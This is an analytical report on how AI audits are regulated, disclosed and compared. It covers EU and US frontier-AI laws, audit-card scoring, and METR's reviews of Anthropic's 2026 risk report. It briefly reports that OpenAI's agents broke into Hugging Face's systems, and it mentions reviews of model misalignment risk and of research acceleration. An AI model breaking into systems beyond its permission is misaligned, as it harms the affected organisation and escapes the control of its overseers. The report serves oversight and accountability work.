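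Their methods differed as a result. In *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues compared how selected audits handled three duties that depend on algorithms: the ban on using profiling to target adverts at minors, the ban on using sensitive data to target adverts, and the requirement that recommendation systems be transparent. They found significant inconsistencies in method and a lack of technical depth.

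This matters, for example, when auditing the ban on profiling minors. One auditor might read the platform's policy, interview an engineer and inspect a settings page. Another might open a few hundred accounts with a stated age of 15, give them different browsing habits and record whether the adverts change. Both could issue a positive opinion, but only the second would have tested whether the system complies with the policy. Some duties are also vague, such as taking "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors.

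The standard three-point opinion makes Digital Services Act audits look more comparable than they are, but Solarova and colleagues could identify the inconsistencies only because the act made auditors describe their methods publicly. These descriptions take longer to read than the number published under Local Law 144, which readers can compare if they know the data behind it, but they cover far more. Both laws let the audited company choose its auditor, so opinion shopping remains possible.

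### Frontier AI

Lawmakers regulating the most capable AI models first relied on developers to disclose information themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift since then from self-reporting to independent verification, but only one measure in the table below is an enacted law that requires a compliance audit.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit | Who sees the scope and method |
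|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is voluntary | No compliance audit, but outside model evaluations with exceptions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Not required | The public gets summaries of the developer's own assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed and amended; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not required | Much as in California |
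| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Required every year | The public, in a redacted report |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House | Required every year, with closer assessment of the largest developers | The public, in redacted reports; officials can see more |

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the act another way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

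Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The evaluators don't audit whether the company has followed the Code.

The developer sends the AI Office a detailed report on each model. It covers how the developer tested the model, the access and resources the evaluators had, and a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection is useful because it stops the developer from picking flattering examples. The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore publish almost nothing and argue that more wasn't necessary, though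 a conscientious one might publish a great deal.

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could meet this last requirement by truthfully reporting that none did. If it used outside evaluators, it doesn't have to publish their reports or describe their methods in any detail.

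California's law also requires reporting for only some incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that it didn't require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood could therefore investigate only because OpenAI agreed.

According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's. The amended RAISE Act doesn't require audits and is close to California's law.

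#### Illinois

Illinois went further than either state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the new act as the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

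The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and state the auditor's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

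The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a framework that covers the required topics and has followed it. A developer that falls short of a cautious framework could therefore get a worse report than one that follows an undemanding framework. Readers need to see the framework alongside the audit to know what "substantially complied" means.

A developer can forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or work off the premises, but the list of required contents in the Senate's text doesn't expressly include such restrictions. Nor does it expressly include the dates covered or anything the auditor left out. A careful auditor would probably report all of this under "methodology", but a report could omit it and still meet every listed requirement.

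State officials may not see much more than the public does. The text gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", and under that clause neither has a clear right to see what the developer removed.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed disclosure rules of these measures. Its sponsors, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026.

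The bill has two levels of outside scrutiny. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The required contents of the audit report are nearly identical to those in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and revenue above $5 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the compliance audit doesn't do.

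The verification organisation would report at least every six months. Each report would have to describe the scope, the period covered, the materials reviewed, the methods, and any material limit on scope, access or information. These requirements cover most of what a good scope statement needs, including the items missing from the Illinois list. The lead assessor would certify that the report omits nothing material.

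The bill requires a judgement that would be difficult to check, namely whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The NTIA considered disclosure most important for audits like this, which weigh many factors. The Commerce Department would approve each organisation's methods and benchmarks when licensing it, but the bill doesn't expressly require the department to publish them.

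The developer would publish each report within 30 days, describing the nature of any redactions and the reasons for them. It could redact only on a fixed list of grounds, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could remove any non-public information under their agreements with METR. But one ground is the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which an assessor spends much of its time on, so a developer could try to use this ground to remove the evidence for the main conclusion. Federal law officers, and state attorneys general who opt in, could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The department could read the full text and would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction met the bill's conditions. Ordinary readers couldn't ask for a review, and the bill exempts assessment material held by the department from freedom of information requests.

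Readers might also keep relying on a finding that the assessor has withdrawn. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the assessor has to tell the department and the developer within seven days. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the favourable report could stay on the developer's website for months until the next one replaced it. The developer's plans for fixing problems and the assessor's opinion of those plans also go to the department and don't have to be published. Officials need this information first, and a public warning about an unfixed weakness could help attackers. The bill could still require a short public notice that a finding no longer stands, without giving the reason.

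Another provision would make a licensed organisation immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might take on the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the threat of being sued also gives financial auditors a reason to be careful. With that threat largely gone for AI assessors, the published account of an assessor's methods and the department's power to revoke its licence would matter more.

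It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new wording on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

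The bill could replace the state laws if Congress passes it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The first federal compliance audits would be due at least a year after enactment. Assessments of very large developers would start later, because the department would first have to write the rules and license assessors. Illinois could lose its audits before the federal ones began, depending on when the limits on state law took effect.

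## Judging and comparing published audits

Even when a law makes a company publish an audit, readers still have to decide how far to trust it. Experts consulted for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) said that people in the field mostly do this informally, based on an evaluator's reputation and their impressions of its earlier work. A hospital group that has never heard of the auditor can't do that, so it has to judge the audit by the report's contents.

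### Scoring one report with an audit card

In April 2025 Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card, a checklist of the background that readers need to interpret an audit. They drew it from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with people who design, write and use evaluations. They meant it for auditors, who can publish the card separately or include its contents in a report. Readers can also use it to score a finished report.

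The card has six features, each covering one kind of information, and three principles (justification, assumptions and limitations) that apply to all of them. Each part gets 0 for no information in the report, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The table shows scores for the invented audit of DoseGuide, the medicine chatbot, based only on the audit's scope statement, record of the dose test and redaction summary.

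| Part of the card | What to look for | DoseGuide's score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 1. Pharmacists wrote and marked the questions, but the auditor doesn't describe its own experience. |
| Scope | The version, components, risks and exclusions, and what would make the findings out of date | 2. The scope statement covers all of these. |
| Method | The tests, why they suit the question, and how to interpret the scores | 2. Another auditor could repeat the dose test. |
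| Access and resources | The access level, staff, time and computing power | 1. The auditor used the public website and couldn't see the model's reasoning, but readers don't know how many people did the work. |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditor, conflicts of interest, and contract terms | 1. Readers know what Corvane could remove, but not how it chose the auditor or what it paid. |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to report a mistake | 0. The auditor mentions neither. |
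| Justification | Reasons for the auditor's choices | 1. The auditor explains why it used free-text questions, but not why the pass mark is 98%. |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the test to reflect real use | 0. The questions came from calls to a helpline, and the auditor doesn't explain why typed questions would be similar. |
| Limitations | What could make the findings wrong or narrow | 2. The auditor reports the marking errors and the lack of follow-up questions. |

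The scores add up to 10 out of 18, an average of 1.1, but the average is less useful than the individual scores because it can hide a serious gap. An auditor that scored 0 on integrity and 2 on everything else would average 1.8, and readers still wouldn't know whether the developer had promised it a bonus for a good result. It is more useful to check which items scored zero and whether they matter for the decision at hand. For example, Staufer and colleagues point out that red-teaming results can change dramatically with the level of access, so a zero for access weakens a red-teaming report more than it would most others.

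### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues used the card to score 20 reports on frontier systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Scope averaged 1.25, procedures 1.15, access and resources 0.35, and integrity 0.15. Most reports mentioned limitations (1.30), but few set out their assumptions in detail (0.56). None gave conditions under which its findings would go out of date.

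Only three reports, all of them developers' own papers, scored anything for integrity, and even these mostly described the contracts of people who had taken the tests as a human comparison. The survey's seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes) all scored zero for integrity, although readers turn to outside evaluators largely because they expect them to be independent. The evaluators may have left the information out because nobody had asked for it. Of 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosures about integrity and two about access.

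The survey measured how thoroughly people reported their work, not how well they did it. A report could get full marks for review by disclosing that it had no outside review and justifying this. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of developers' papers and summaries about new models, which they hadn't written as audits. Scores also varied with the type of document. Meta's full paper on Llama 3 averaged 1.11 and its shorter model card 0.78, so a reader should look for the long version before concluding that a developer has disclosed nothing.

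More recent evidence gives little sign of improvement. The *Evaluation Cards* project, whose findings came out in June 2026, tracks individual test results, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's. The two projects also share a researcher, Anka Reuel. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 documentation items, such as what the benchmark is meant to measure and its known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the items. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had published scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' results included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of those settings on average.

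The figure of exactly zero is probably due partly to how the project collects its data. The project draws heavily on leaderboards and automatic converters, which can miss a setting that a developer mentioned on page 90 of a PDF. But reporting a setting there doesn't help readers much if they have to search a long document for the details behind every score.

Stanford researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023, scoring developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100 from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used to train their models, and how people use the models after release.

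The fall in the average score is hard to interpret because the index changed at the same time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. Adding companies can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* treats that drop as a real loss of transparency, but the stricter indicators might explain part of it. The average also describes hardly any of the companies, because their scores form three clusters, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM at the top (Stanford University, 2025).

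### How to compare two audits

Suppose a second auditor, hired by a pharmacy chain, reports that DoseGuide answers 99% of questions about doses correctly and is "safe". Corvane's auditor found that DoseGuide answered about 97% correctly and missed its target. A reader can check whether the two audits conflict by working through six questions in order and stopping at any mismatch that can't be corrected.

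1. **Did the auditors ask the same question?** Both measured accuracy on doses, so the reader can carry on with that. But only Corvane's auditor had people try to provoke dangerous advice, so the second auditor's "safe" has nothing to set against that part of the first audit.
2. **Did they examine the same system?** If the second auditor tested a later version with an updated medicines database, DoseGuide may simply have improved. For rival products, the systems differ by design, and the reader should check that both auditors tested complete products, with filters on, at about the same time.
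3. **Were the tests comparable?** Multiple-choice questions are usually easier than free-text ones, and the second auditor may have marked more leniently. If both auditors published their counts, a reader can correct for some differences, such as how they treated refusals.
4. **Did they have comparable access and resources?** Either auditor could measure accuracy through the public website. If the question were whether Corvane gives auditors a more careful version than patients get, access would matter a great deal.
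5. **Do the ranges of uncertainty overlap?** If they do, chance may explain the difference, although two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference is real.
6. **Do the conclusions differ?** Two auditors can agree that DoseGuide is 97% accurate and still disagree about whether it is fit for use, because one required 98% and the other 95%. That is a disagreement about standards, and more testing won't settle it.

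The order of the questions matters because conclusions are the easiest part of a report to find and the most tempting to compare. Answering the second or third question will probably resolve most apparent conflicts.

How much an auditor's access matters when comparing audits depends on what the auditors found. If an auditor with only a public account gets DoseGuide to recommend a fatal dose, the finding is still valid even if another auditor with full access to the model found nothing wrong, because the second auditor may not have tried the same thing. But if the auditor with less access found nothing, that is very weak evidence against a problem found by the one with more.

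Agreement between audits needs the same checks as disagreement. Two auditors who both relied on Corvane's complaint records would both be wrong if Corvane had lost half of them, so their agreement would add little support to either audit's findings.

Two audits often can't be compared. They may address different questions, one report may leave out the version or the kind of test, or the tests may differ in a way that no recalculation can fix. In these cases, readers shouldn't favour the newer report or the better-known auditor by default. Each audit may still be useful for its own question, and readers may be able to get the missing details by email. If the decision is important, the hospital group can pay one auditor to test both products in the same way.

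The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* gives similar advice about single scores. It warns that claims that one model beats another are often invalid because the test set-ups differed. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards* project flags results when scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%. The flag does not account for chance variation, so it is best used as a prompt to look more closely.

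### Anthropic's August report and METR's review of it

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to July 15. One section covered AI that speeds up AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. On November 5, METR published a review of that section and its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October.

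| | Anthropic's report | METR's review | METR's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How risky is AI-driven research, and has it doubled the pace? | Do the section's conclusions hold? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
| Findings apply to | July 15 | July 15 | October |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's internal data | A private version of the report, and other internal data | Internal data and interviews |
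| Conclusion | Low risk; less than twice as fast | Low risk, but a warning threshold may already have been crossed | About twice as fast as before |

Anthropic's "less than twice" and METR's "about twice" apply to different months and measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic understated its speed. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

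Both statements could be true of the same month. If the pace of research doubled, then by METR's estimate of AI's share, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Research could therefore be moving twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would without AI. This is a simplification, since AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

The fair comparison is between Anthropic's section and METR's review of it, because both cover the same models on the same date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

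The threshold appears to be the one Cotra describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets it if its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

The tests, the access and the uncertainty help explain the disagreement. METR worked largely from Anthropic's own evidence. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR and Anthropic's agreement that the risk was low is therefore less reassuring than if they had reached it from separate evidence.

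According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

Anthropic and METR hardly disagreed about the number. Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, which it described publicly as "less than two". METR told the public that the estimate was too close to 2 to settle whether the true figure was lower. Even modest uncertainty leaves a substantial chance that it is above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and this seems right. Anthropic's wording was consistent with its estimate, and the company had reasons to think the estimate was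 too high, but someone reading only the public report could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3.

The public could learn this only because METR had seen both versions and could describe the difference. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison but, to its credit, did not. The comparison still appeared 12 weeks after the report, and until then readers had only the less informative wording.

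Public evidence isn't enough to determine whether the July models had crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from the published report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In the same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both statements date from November, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong in August.

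METR reviewed another section of the same report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state at the top that their work was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review.

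METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report came out 16 days apart. The reviewers asked different questions and had very different access, so a favourable finding in one does not support the other. Jurkovic and colleagues' opening statement lets a reader see these differences in under a minute, whereas somebody who had heard only that "METR reviewed Anthropic's August report" might well assume that METR had examined the whole document equally closely.

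Comparing editions of the report is also difficult. METR had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, so a change in the company's conclusion between the two editions could come from the models, the threshold or both. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had also saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

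### Does disclosure achieve its aims?

The NTIA expected published scope and methods to make audits more credible and easier to understand and compare. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI audits, for instance by giving some buyers a full report and others only its conclusion, then checking who chose better. The card survey, the *Evaluation Cards* data and the transparency index all measure how much people disclose, but not the effects of disclosure. New York City's hiring law is one of the few natural experiments, but so few employers posted an audit that it mostly shows what happens when disclosure is easy to avoid.

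The best evidence on reporting checklists comes from medicine. Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. A 2012 Cochrane review led by Lucy Turner combined 50 studies covering more than 16,000 trials. Trials in endorsing journals were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically clear on only five. The largest effect was on whether researchers explained how they had stopped staff from predicting which treatment the next patient would get. Trials in endorsing journals were about 81% more likely to include this explanation.

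This suggests that a checklist can improve reporting, though perhaps not by much. Few of the 50 studies allowed for other differences between the journals, and the endorsing journals may have been more careful anyway. The review measured how completely researchers described their trials, which doesn't show that the trials were better or that doctors made better decisions. A journal editor can also send back an incomplete paper, while most AI auditors publish without anyone in that position. A checklist would probably do less for AI audits unless a regulator or a large customer sent back incomplete reports.

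Some evidence suggests that documentation affects what people do. For *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads then tended to rise. Because the models hadn't changed, the result shows that documentation attracts users, but not that it leads them to choose better models.

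Individual cases show that scrutiny can find mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

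METR then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a problem that is much harder to correct than a miscount. The case is better evidence for giving reviewers access than for publication, because METR used the company's non-public materials as well as the report.

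Publication can still reveal things that nobody outside had thought to ask about. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports at first but changed his mind because they contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company hadn't been obliged to reveal. His approval depends on Anthropic not quietly leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't check.

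### Empty checklists and unread reports

One objection to a checklist is that people will fill it in without telling readers anything. For example, an auditor can complete the limitations section by writing "no test is perfect". TAIRC, an AI transparency research group, makes this point in *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, citing Liang and colleagues' main study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. The sections that developers filled in least often included evaluation, limitations and environmental impact.

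Those figures show that people skip the hard sections, not that they fill them with empty phrases. Both leave the reader uninformed, but a blank is easier to spot. Asking for facts that somebody could get wrong helps prevent empty phrases. People can answer "Describe your limitations" with a platitude, but "How many of the accepted answers did a person recheck, and how many were wrong?" requires two numbers. Staufer and colleagues accept that it is hard to verify everything an auditor reports, and that small organisations may not have time to complete the card. A short list of checkable facts would help with both problems.

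Few people may also read the reports. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees thought that other evaluators used them more than policymakers did, because policymakers lack the time and often the technical knowledge. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and The Next Web complained in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that most of the coverage had led with the company's raised estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in a later section, where Anthropic revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some conversations for 11 months.

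That example can support either side. Many journalists missed the disclosure or played it down, but only one had to find it and tell everybody else. Long reports can therefore work when a company is prominent enough to attract people who will read 186 pages. DoseGuide isn't that prominent, so probably nobody will read its audit if the hospital group doesn't.

The usual answer is to write in layers, with a plain summary on top and the full record underneath. When settings are missing, for example, the *Evaluation Cards* website shows researchers a list of them and policymakers a one-sentence explanation that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. TAIRC recommends that the summary give the main finding with its most important limitation and mark untested topics as "not evaluated". A summary without the limitation would be worse than a long report because more people would read it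 and could be misled.

### When a weak audit looks strong

The hardest objection to answer is that good reporting can make a bad audit look trustworthy. Suppose a third auditor asks DoseGuide 50 easy multiple-choice questions. The auditor names its staff, publishes its contract and fee, explains every choice, has an outsider check the report, and admits that the questions were easy. This audit could score 18 out of 18 on the card. The audit with 1,000 free-text questions, which found that DoseGuide had missed its target, scored 10, so a buyer who saw only the totals would trust the weaker audit.

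Staufer and colleagues say clearly that their scores don't measure quality, but people who quote scores tend to leave out such warnings. The extra downloads in Liang and colleagues' experiment suggest that thorough documentation can make a product more appealing whatever its quality. If so, developers would have a reason to pay for well-presented audits with easy tests.

Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because if the third auditor had published only "DoseGuide passed", the audit would have been just as weak and nobody could have found out. Disclosure lets a pharmacist read the 50 questions and tell the hospital group that they prove very little. Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends on how many people rely on the total score and how many read the questions or listen to somebody who has read them.

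This is an argument against using the card as a seal of approval. The EvalEval Coalition refuses to award one or to rank models. Anyone who publishes a reporting score should put next to it a separate judgement of how much the evidence could have revealed, such as an AI Assurance Level. Auditors can also state a test's weakness in the same sentence as its result: "DoseGuide answered all 50 questions correctly, but most pharmacy students would too." Readers can read the method first and decide how much a pass would show before they find out whether the system passed.
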